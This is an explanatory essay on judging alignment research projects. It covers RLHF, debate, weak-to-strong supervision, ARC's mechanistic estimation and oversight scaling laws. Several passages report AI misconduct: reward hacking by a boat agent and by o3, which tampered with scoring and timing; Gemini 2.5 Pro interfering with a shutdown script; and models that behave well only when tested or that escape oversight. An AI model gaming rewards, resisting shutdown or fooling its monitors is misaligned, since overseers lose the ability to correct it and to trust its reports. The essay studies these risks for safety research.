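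Ngo suggests that people state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and publicly acknowledge when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. A researcher can do this with little effort, for example by writing down that she expects no company to use her method within two years, and what she will do if one does.

### When alignment decides what a company releases

Christiano argued in 2023 that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at the time, but that its importance would grow. A company might train a new model but hold it back because the model does things in tests that nobody authorised.

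A method that fixed this problem could let a company release a more capable model sooner without adding to the model's latent ability. That would raise Christiano's *B* for this kind of research. But a company with an expensive model it can't sell has a strong incentive to find a fix itself, so an outside researcher who finds one may save it only a little time. Releasing a model three months earlier also isn't the same as speeding up AI development by three months, because the company has already trained the model.

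Christiano thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by leaving such problems unsolved, so that it stays bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones. The comparison is fair when the fix makes the model safer. If the fix only hides the problem from the company's tests, it would have been better to delay the release.

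### Speeding up the abilities that alignment research needs

Some researchers deliberately want to make AI better at alignment research, even though this adds capability. They expect AI systems to eventually do a large share of this research, and fear that the systems will be much better at capabilities work, where software can often check the results, than at alignment research.

A made-up example shows what such a project has to achieve. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years of capabilities research away at human speed, and that AI makes capabilities research five times as fast and alignment research twice as fast.

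| | Speed of capabilities research | Speed of alignment research | Calendar time left | Alignment research done, in years at human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 5× | 2× | 2 years | 4 |
| Project that mostly helps alignment | 6× | 4× | 1 year 8 months | 6.7 |
| Project that helps both equally | 10× | 4× | 1 year | 4 |

The second project gets much more alignment research done before dangerous AI arrives. The third doubles the speed of alignment research, but no more of it gets done because the time available halves. The third project also halves the time for everything that AI does not speed up, such as passing laws or the slow serial thinking in Soares's model. Even the second project leaves four months less for these.

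The dispute is about whether people can improve alignment research without improving capabilities research about as much. Ngo doubts it, arguing in *What just happened?* that making models better at one is extremely similar to making them better at the other. He thinks that if people had tried to make models better at alignment research a few years earlier, they might well have invented reasoning models. He also suspects that the next big obstacle to more capable AI may be finding ways to grade work that software cannot check. If so, research on scalable oversight could remove that obstacle for everyone, while the methods it produces are still too weak to supervise much more capable systems.

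An alignment researcher told Ngo that the case for improving models at conceptual research was very tenuous, and that he wished people would stop. Marks is more hopeful. He wants each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, so it must be good at tasks such as investigating an incident and writing an accurate report. He argues that if this plan has any chance of working, even small improvements in these abilities are very valuable.

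Marks's example suggests that a researcher might favour tools that help people investigate a model's misbehaviour, because they probably speed up alignment research more than capabilities research. A general improvement in planning experiments or judging ideas probably speeds up both by similar amounts, so the result would be no better than the one in the third row of the table.

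## Judging research that has no use on current models

A researcher can keep the risk of speeding up AI low by working on something no developer can use yet, such as a theorem about idealised agents or a small simulated world in which an agent misbehaves. But this work may never become useful, and nobody can test it on the superhuman systems it is for. People did a lot of this work in the 2010s, and AI has since become much more capable, so she can learn from how that work has turned out.

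### Theory of agents, worst-case methods and toy worlds

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on mathematical theory. In 2015, for example, its researchers studied an agent with a shutdown button. If the agent expects 10 units of value from continuing to work and 1 unit from being shut down, it will stop people from pressing the button. If the numbers are reversed, it will trick someone into pressing it. The researchers considered giving the agent 9 extra units for shutting down, so that both outcomes are worth 10. The agent then has no reason to prevent or cause a shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, and would remove it for a trivial gain. They found no design that met all their requirements.

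The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded in 2021, looks for methods that would work even under worst-case assumptions. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to invent a plausible story in which it fails. If the story holds up, they drop or change the method. ARC's best-known problem is about a diamond in a vault. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and people train a second part of it, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI may know this, but people can train the reporter only on cases they can check. A reporter that says what a person watching the video would believe therefore scores the same in training as one that says what the AI knows. ARC wanted a training method that reliably produces the second kind. Its public contest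 in early 2022 drew nearly 200 proposals, but none solved the problem in the worst case.

A researcher can also build a toy world to demonstrate a problem. In 2017, DeepMind published a set of small grid worlds, including one in which an agent gets a reward for every tomato that looks watered. The agent can water the tomatoes, or it can step on a square that puts a bucket over its head and makes every tomato look watered. Agents trained with standard learning algorithms learned to step on the bucket square.

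### Reasons to do the work early

In 2015 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, explained that its researchers chose problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. One example is building a machine that only has to make as much diamond as possible, a simpler goal than human values. Even with unlimited computing power, nobody knows how to write the program for this machine, because nobody knows how to make diamond the goal of a machine that has learned its own way of describing the world.

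Soares compared this to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could choose good moves by searching ahead, and with unlimited computing power such a program would play perfectly. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997, but programmers had long known what they were trying to approximate. Language models are a counterexample, because developers built them without first working out an ideal program for conversation and still cannot say in detail how they work.

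Another advantage of theory is that a theorem holds for every system that meets its assumptions, including a superhuman one. An experiment on a current model shows only what that model did on one set of tasks, and the researcher has to guess how far the result extends.

Some failures may also stay hidden until a system is very capable. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to be used as widely as possible to serve its own long-term goals. If it knows when people are testing it, it will behave well in every test, and further training may only make it smarter. A researcher who waits to observe this failure may learn about it too late, and if Soares is right about serial work, she can't make up for a late start by hiring more people.

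### Reasons to doubt it

A researcher who trains a model finds out within days whether her idea worked, but someone working on the theory of superhuman agents may pursue a mistaken idea for years because she can't test it on any existing system. This problem affects some early work much more than the rest. Christiano pointed out in 2022 that if a plan depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can test whether they understand the internals of harmless models. They have no such test for a theory of how perfectly rational agents should bargain with copies of themselves.

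The theorist may also describe the problem wrongly. MIRI's work on the shutdown button assumes that an agent has an explicit function that assigns a value to each outcome, and that its designers can edit this function. Developers of language models don't write such a function. They adjust billions of weights until the model behaves as they want, and nobody knows whether the resulting model has anything like a stable set of values.

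A team doing worst-case research rejects every method with a plausible failure story, so it will reject some that would have worked, and it may spend years on a failure that would never have happened. There may also be no method that works in the worst case.

Finally, someone may find a practical method that makes the theory unnecessary. This risk is larger when AI is advancing quickly, because theorists have to guess the design of the systems they are preparing for.

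### Learning from human feedback, from 2017 on

The best example of work that carried over to later models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the agent to score well on it. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing a definition of one, using about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour to make.

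The results were uneven. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the true score. In the game Q\*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. One simulated hand, trained to grasp an object, learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

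Five years later, OpenAI used the same reward formula to train InstructGPT. The problem with the hand, where the system pleased the judge without doing the task well, had also recurred in 2019, when OpenAI first applied the method to summaries. Its model learned to copy whole sentences from the text because the labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

This is weaker support for theory than it may seem. RLHF was practical from the start, and it clearly might be useful for tasks that are hard to score. Researchers could also improve it in steps, moving from games to summaries to general instructions. The early experiments did not reveal some important facts, such as that RLHF would lower small language models' general scores while raising those of large ones.

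### Reward hacking, from boats to leading models

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. It appeared in simple settings long before it mattered commercially. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, crashing and catching fire as it went. It never finished the race but scored about 20% more than human players.

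In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests leading AI models, reported similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3. Asked to make a program faster, o3 once wrote code that found and returned the answer the scoring software had already computed, and it also interfered with the timing. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano argues that no conceptually surprising change is needed to get from a model that tries to get reward by hacking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to one that would try to take over a government.

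The toy demonstrations described this failure correctly. The boat and o3 have almost nothing in common as software, but people trained both to increase a score that was only a stand-in for what they wanted. The demonstrations were much less useful for finding a remedy. In the tomato grid world, a designer can fix the problem by removing the bucket, but nobody can list every such shortcut for a model that writes its own code and uses the internet.

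This example is also easy to pick in hindsight. Researchers described many possible failures in the 2010s, and nobody has counted how many appeared in later systems. A fair estimate would need that count, including the forgotten demonstrations.

### Debate, and a theorem whose assumption failed

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced debate with a theorem and a toy experiment. They modeled the human judge as a computer that can only do short calculations. Such a judge can check an answer if someone supplies a short proof. If two perfect debaters argue in front of the judge, it can settle a much larger class of questions, including ones where any full proof would be too long to read. The judge can do this because it only has to examine the step the debaters disagree about.

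The experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing those pixels. The judge picked the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random.

Christiano tried debate and task decomposition, in which people split a hard question into easier ones, but the language models he used turned out to be about a hundred times too small. A model that can barely follow an argument can't be used to test whether argument helps a judge. His earlier debate experiment, in which the judge saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, did not show how large a model would need to be.

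Experiments in which people debated each other revealed a deeper problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater can make a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest debater may be sure there is a mistake without being able to find it. The theorem excludes this case by assuming perfect debaters, who could always find the mistake. The proof was correct, but it did not cover people or AI systems, whose abilities are limited. The experiments were cheap, and researchers learned this from them before models were good enough to debate.

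### Theory that later methods overtook

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) listed several practical safety problems, including how to train an agent when people can judge only a small share of what it does. It suggested studying agents that see their reward on only a few occasions. Christiano, a coauthor, had written about the same problem elsewhere. A year later, the reward model largely solved this version of the problem by predicting how people would judge the agent's behavior. The harder version, in which people can't judge the work even when they look at it, is still unsolved.

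The theory of the shutdown button has a more mixed record. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interference with a shutdown script showed that the danger the theory describes is still relevant, but a clearer prompt stopped the interference without MIRI's equations. A clearer prompt might not stop a system that understood its instructions and had its own reasons to keep running, which is the case MIRI was considering.

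MIRI also produced results that seem likely to last. In 2016 its researchers described an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, though it is far too slow to use. The result improved understanding, but nobody has used it to align a model. In 2024 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

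### Do existing methods have limits?

Christiano came back to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control "break down" before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

He gives a reason why each main kind of current research may fall short. Some researchers adjust training so that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but very capable models may learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however people set it up. Others monitor models and restrict what they can do, which stops working once people can't recognise a harmful action even when someone points it out. A third group tries to detect misalignment, but if they find it, they may have no good response except to use more of the methods that are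 failing.

In that case, he thinks current research gives people time to develop something new, but probably only months or years. They would spend much of that time on emergencies, and AI systems might still produce conceptual work that only looks good. He therefore wants people to do some of the thinking now, and considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan.

The first exchange in the comments is about what "existing methods" means. One commenter objected that it makes no sense to say the methods might "scale" to superhuman models when current models already don't do what people intend. Christiano answered that he was talking about takeover, which he doesn't expect from existing systems, and that developers could push the methods much harder than they do. He called this one of the main arguments against a project like ARC. If the methods would work if applied well, a technical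 researcher may do more good by helping to apply them.

The commenter was not persuaded. He thought most of what people call alignment research consists of building reinforcement learning tasks loosely associated with good behaviour. He said that recent security incidents had occurred at similar rates in all companies' models, even though the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. He thought no method in use had a chance of working on much more capable systems, though he conceded that adjusting the training tasks might conceivably be enough. Christiano replied that he did count such adjustments as existing methods, and thought they were more likely to work than the commenter did.

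The two mostly agree about how current models behave, but they disagree about whether that behavior shows the limits of the methods or only careless use of them. Neither proposed a measurement that would settle this. The incident rates would be good evidence for the commenter if someone had compared models on the same tasks with the same safeguards, but he gave no figures. Even if he is right, that shows only that people need new methods, not that ARC's theory will provide them.

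Another commenter doubted that anyone could find alignment inside a model. Whether an employee acted as the manager intended depends on what the manager wanted and was mistaken about, and on how the action affected others, so a complete account of the employee's brain would not settle the question. The same holds for a model, so somebody still has to say which outcomes count as failures.

### What ARC is trying to do

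ARC wants to find explanations of what a neural network does and use them to predict how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. Christiano says this depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. If simulated billiard balls gather at one side of the table, physicists can eventually work out why. He thinks this is very likely true of neural networks too. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was, so a computer could search for both the network and its explanation. He gives this less than even odds.

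The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by the physicist Michael Winer, describes the plan in more detail. Software would record structure as it forms in a model during training, and use this record to estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate, without having to wait for an example of catastrophic behaviour.

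The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a term that Winer admits ARC can't define precisely. Roughly, it can't rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. An ordinary tester who sees a model do well on 100 random inputs assumes that it does well in general. A deceptive model could exploit that assumption by behaving well whenever it recognises a test.

One reason to watch training is theoretical. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights could hide an algorithm this way, then in the worst case, studying the finished model would not reveal it. ARC's researchers hope to avoid this problem by recording how the algorithm formed during training.

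People could not read an explanation of this kind. Christiano gave the example of a chess program in the comments. ARC's software would never report that the program "isn't trying", but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall when the program wasn't trying. Similarly, people could ask how likely they are to find something horribly wrong if they investigate an incident. The answer would not help if the AI had acted so that even an investigation would find nothing, and Christiano says this case needs further philosophical work.

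### What ARC has tested

ARC's *matching sampling principle* conjectures that for any kind of network there is a mechanistic method that estimates average behaviour at least as well as random testing does for the same amount of computation. Take one artificial neuron with two random inputs, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The total has mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the neuron's average output is

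1 / √(2π) ≈ 0.399

Getting a typical error of 0.001 by testing random inputs would take about 340,000 of them.

In later layers the values no longer follow a normal distribution, so the calculation becomes approximate. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, carry a summary of the values from layer to layer. It contains their averages, how they vary together, and further numbers called cumulants, which measure how far they depart from a normal distribution. Including more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation. For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a typical error of *ε*, the time needed grows in proportion to

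*n* / *ε*² for their best method, and *n*² / *ε*² for random testing

The proof covers networks of fixed depth with a certain class of neurons, when *ε* is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat random testing over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events. This matters for safety because if a model fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of finding no failure.

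These networks were untrained, with random weights. A trained network is harder to analyse because training has put structure into it. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents tiny trained networks, including several that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights in the network | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What ARC could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
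| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood, with an estimate roughly as efficient as random testing |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood, with no estimate that matches random testing |

The smallest network decides between two numbers by multiplying each by a coefficient and comparing the results. For some inputs, the two coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network goes wrong only when the numbers are almost the same. From this, ARC's researchers calculated an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate they measured.

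In the 432-weight network, the researchers found neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and of what the largest would be without certain entries. They could make sense of 5 of the 16 neurons this way, but most of the others had too many connections. They would consider it a major breakthrough to match random testing on this network. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claimed to have calculated the network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but his code is private, so outsiders can't check the claim. Leading language models have billions of times as many weights as this network.

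ARC's partial understanding was enough to build better networks by hand. One finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 99% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for the trained network, though the handmade network uses 22 neurons instead of 16. Soares expects that people who understand a model will be able to improve it before they can align it, and here the improvement came before the full explanation. Nobody needs a neural network for this task, so the gain was harmless. But if ARC's estimators ever work on large trained models, companies may be able to use them to train more capable models. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues already used theirs to train a small network to imitate another one.

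Winer acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet have a single non-trivial example in which it fully understands how to find structure and use it in an estimate. He says continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". He adds that the team has spent little time on real-world data, and even less on deciding what a model should be aligned to. It has mostly set aside a plan to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, because nobody can yet state the idea as a precise conjecture.

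Christiano puts the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Counting smaller benefits too, he thinks its work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He was recruiting for the project when he made these guesses, and he gives no calculation that others could check. But he expects a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the approach fails. ARC has also opened part of the problem to outsiders through a contest to improve its estimators for random networks. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor, says that ARC had a reputation for being unusually theoretical. ARC now gets much more feedback than that reputation suggests.

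### When early work is more likely to carry over

The cases above support only rough advice, because they are few and people remember successes better than failures. A result from a toy system is more likely to carry over if the same mechanism causes the behaviour in the later system. Reward hacking met this condition because training strengthened whatever raised the score in both the boat and o3. A researcher who gets a maze agent to "deceive" another agent should ask whether a language model would come to deceive people for the same reason, which it would not if she wrote the deception into the maze agent's rules.

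A researcher judging a theorem should list its assumptions and ask which ones a superhuman system would meet. Debaters with limited ability don't meet the assumption of perfect play, and language models have no value function that designers can edit. ARC's proof assumes random weights and inputs from a known distribution, and neither assumption holds for a trained model that talks to the public. A failed assumption may show her what to work on next, but until she can replace it, the theorem isn't evidence about the system she is worried about.

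She should also look for a prediction she can check on a system between her toy model and a superhuman one. RLHF passed such checks on summaries before anyone used it on general instructions. ARC can move from 32 weights to 432 and then to a few thousand, and Christiano says it is prepared to abandon methods whose compute needs grow faster than those of training. The prediction should include the model size at which she expects the method to start working. Otherwise, if the method fails on a small model, she can't tell whether the idea is wrong or the model is too weak. Christiano had this problem with debate.

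Checks at intermediate scale can't rule out that a method will fail once the system is able to defeat it. Christiano therefore prefers methods that have no particular reason to fail just when a system becomes dangerous. Human ratings do have a reason to fail then, because a system able to take over may also be able to fool its raters. An estimate calculated from the weights might not have this problem, as long as training on the estimate doesn't teach the model to evade it.

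## Judging methods that succeed on current models

A researcher who fixes a failing in a current model has seen her method work, unlike one who proves a theorem about superhuman agents. But she has seen it work only on a model whose answers people can still check. If the method fails on models whose answers people can't check, it will mostly have prevented small harms, and any capability it added will remain. A project that adds capability therefore needs some reason to expect its method to keep working on those models. Researchers can partly test this today by having a weak supervisor, either a person or a small model, oversee a stronger model.

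### A weak model teaching a strong one

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they also fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on correct answers, and they call its performance the ceiling.

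The student might simply copy its supervisor, mistakes included. Or it might work out from the labels what the task is, and then do the task with its own knowledge. The score measures how far it gets beyond copying:

share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the score is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

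| Task | Gap recovered with simple fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some narrow gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
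| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training the student on the task's text without labels |

The results were weakest for predicting people's preferences, which is what the reward model does in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF will probably work poorly on superhuman models.

One problem is that a student can learn its supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the two was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more of the gap on the language questions, but identifying that moment requires the correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) similarly cites large experiments in which adding more of the teacher's labels eventually eliminated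 the student's advantage. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that confident mistakes in the labels do much more damage when the student is later given examples unlike its training data. More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did.

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their experiment differs from the real problem:

- A superhuman model will probably be good at predicting what people would say, because it will have read so much of what they wrote. It could easily learn to give the answer its human supervisor expects. The large models in the experiment had less reason to have learned how a small model goes wrong, so they may have found copying harder.
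- The tasks were ones that people can do, and the large models had read many examples of people doing them. Superhuman skill may not appear in any training text, which could make it harder to draw out.

Both differences make the experiment easier than the real problem, so its failures are more informative than its successes. A method that recovers 10% of the gap here is unlikely to do better when people supervise a superhuman system, while one that recovers 80% might still fail there.

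Success also has a drawback, because a good method would raise the ability developers can elicit from a model on tasks where nobody has correct answers. Burns and colleagues list this immediate usefulness as an advantage of their approach. Weak labels add nothing for a developer who has correct answers, since they draw out what the student model already knows.

### Debate before a judge who knows less

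Most debate experiments are a form of sandwiching, since the judge knows less than the debaters do and the researchers know the right answer.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five such experiments with 507 people in total. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about little-known developments in science and technology, with one true and one false claim in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the claims, taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general subject.

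Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is less than eight points better than random guessing. When a single AI adviser argued for one claim, which could be the right or the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Combining several judges in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debaters had not discussed, and accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that transfers, but their own statistical test gives no evidence that the rise was real.

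Language models were less reliable judges than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, and in most settings it did not help models nearly as much as it helped people. This matters because human judges are slow and expensive, and a developer who trains a model on millions of debates will want another model to judge them.

Earlier results depend heavily on what the debaters know. Carro and colleagues report that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without that advantage, it did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone. A superhuman system's advantage would be mostly in its reasoning, so the experiments with a hidden text may overstate how much debate helps. Similarly, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in several experiments did worse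 with a single adviser than with debate, but these advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time.

The best procedure may also change as the gap between judge and debaters widens. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges but lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. A researcher who tested only one judge could have picked the wrong method for the others.

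### Oversight as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight changes with the gap. They had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat the oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess players use. If the overseer's score in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

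1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%. Each model also had a general capability score, based on how often users of a public website preferred its answers, so the researchers could compare this with its skill in each game. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how likely oversight is to succeed across a gap of 400 points in general capability, even if the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models.

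| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains from greater capability | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group | Both, but the overseer more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | The judge, while debaters hardly gain | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Both, but the opponent more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | The overseer, while the escaping AI hardly gains | 9.4% |

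The estimates fall further for stronger systems. They rest on lines the researchers fitted to models from 2025 or earlier, and some of the games are unrealistic, since playing an AI that escapes in a story is very different from escaping. In the programming game, more capable models produced more backdoors that worked, but the working ones were no harder to spot. The direction of the results is more believable than the exact percentages. The differences between games also matter to a researcher choosing a project. A method is more promising if extra capability helps the overseer more than it helps the system being overseen, and she can check this with existing models.

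### Pushing too hard on a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when RLHF optimises a language model too hard against its reward model. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion weights and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against one of these, and tracked the gold score.

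The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller reward model's own score went on rising. The language model had started to exploit the smaller model's mistakes. The researchers found a formula for each of the two ways they optimised:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*) when the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the best

gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

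Here *d* measures how far the model's output has moved from where it began. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The number α measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and β measures how strongly the exploitation lowers it.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25, and the reward model picks the best of *n* answers. The KL divergence is then ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

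| Answers to choose from | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

With these numbers, searching through 22,000 answers gives a result no better than searching through six.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. This is mildly reassuring about whether the results carry over to larger models, though both models are tiny by current standards. Using larger reward models and training them on more comparisons helped. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, had the same effect as stopping the training earlier, though the researchers warn that this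 may depend on their settings.

Overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's choices.

More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

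√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln *M*. This supports twice as much divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. A developer who wants to optimise much harder therefore needs vastly more human judgements.

Even those judgements won't help if the system can fool the people who make them.

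### The sharp left turn

In experiments so far, oversight has worsened gradually, but Soares expects a sudden break, which he calls the "sharp left turn". He thinks an AI will at some point begin to do well in subjects far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. In his view, it may then be able to threaten the whole world, and its apparent alignment will not extend to these new situations.

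His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes, and so gave them drives such as hunger and a liking for sex. These drives worked well enough until humans became intelligent. Humans then built rockets, which nothing in their evolution had trained them to do, but they did not start to care about spreading their genes, and they invented contraception.

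Soares attributes the difference to what training can teach. Many kinds of tasks reward accurate thinking, so a system learns to think accurately almost whatever its developers train it on. Nothing comparable moves its goals towards what people want. Others add that a capable system corrects its own errors but not its own values. A system that has learned a false rule of arithmetic can look for the cause when its programs fail. Learning to value flattery as well as kindness would not make its programs fail, and whether it gives up flattery depends on what else it values.

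Greater capability may also undo earlier training. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters in video games switch it off and to answer moral questions well. Both efforts work, and the company decides that alignment is easy. Later the AI becomes capable enough to see that being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost anything it wants, and it stops allowing it.

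This is why Soares does not count a current model's good answers to moral questions as evidence that alignment is easy. He admits that people who doubt his view now may go on doubting it until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he can't say in advance which levels. A prediction this hard to test deserves less confidence, but it may still be true.

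The analogy with evolution has weaknesses too. It is a single case, and natural selection could not look inside a brain or anticipate a problem. Soares accepts that people can do better than natural selection but doesn't think current proposals are good enough. Some of his critics point out that language models learn human concepts from text. A model that acts on a concept such as honesty could apply it in new situations, whereas natural selection had only crude drives to work with. But a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it.

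### Having one chance

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger quoted in Astral Codex Ten, says that alignment research is simply capabilities research. He compares it to aviation safety, where no grand theory explains why aeroplanes crash and engineers find and fix small problems. He doubts that alignment researchers will find anything deep without working on the actual systems.

However long researchers practise on weaker systems, the first system able to take over will be the first real test of whether their methods work on one. Aviation engineers can learn from a crash because other people are left alive to investigate it, but an AI that took over might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

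People who expect gradual change reply that this last step could be small. If each new model is a little more capable than the one before, methods that worked on the old model should nearly work on the new one, and new problems should appear first in a mild form. Researchers saw reward hacking, for example, in simple games years before it appeared in leading language models. Christiano, too, thinks existing methods will more likely than not hold until AI is broadly superhuman.

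Even if an AI's abilities grow gradually, its behaviour may change suddenly. For example, an AI that behaves well only until it is able to take over could act very differently after a small gain in ability. Some people who expect a sharp left turn think it will come once AI systems can keep learning without developers retraining them. If so, smooth progress in today's models is weak evidence about whether that turn will happen.

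### Each AI aligning the next

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* offers a different way to avoid a large step. People would align one generation of AI, which would align a slightly more capable successor, and so on, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. AI systems might also be better at alignment than people, for example because they might find it easier to interpret another AI's internals.

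By 2026, some people were stating this as an argument by induction:

1. Today's best models are aligned, or close to it.
2. An aligned AI can align a successor that is only slightly more capable.
3. Every later AI in the chain will therefore be aligned.

Supporters of the starting point say current models mostly try to do what people ask. But after cybersecurity incidents involving its own models in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has added tests for the behaviours involved. A developer that can miss such a problem in its own model can't be sure the chain starts with an aligned model.

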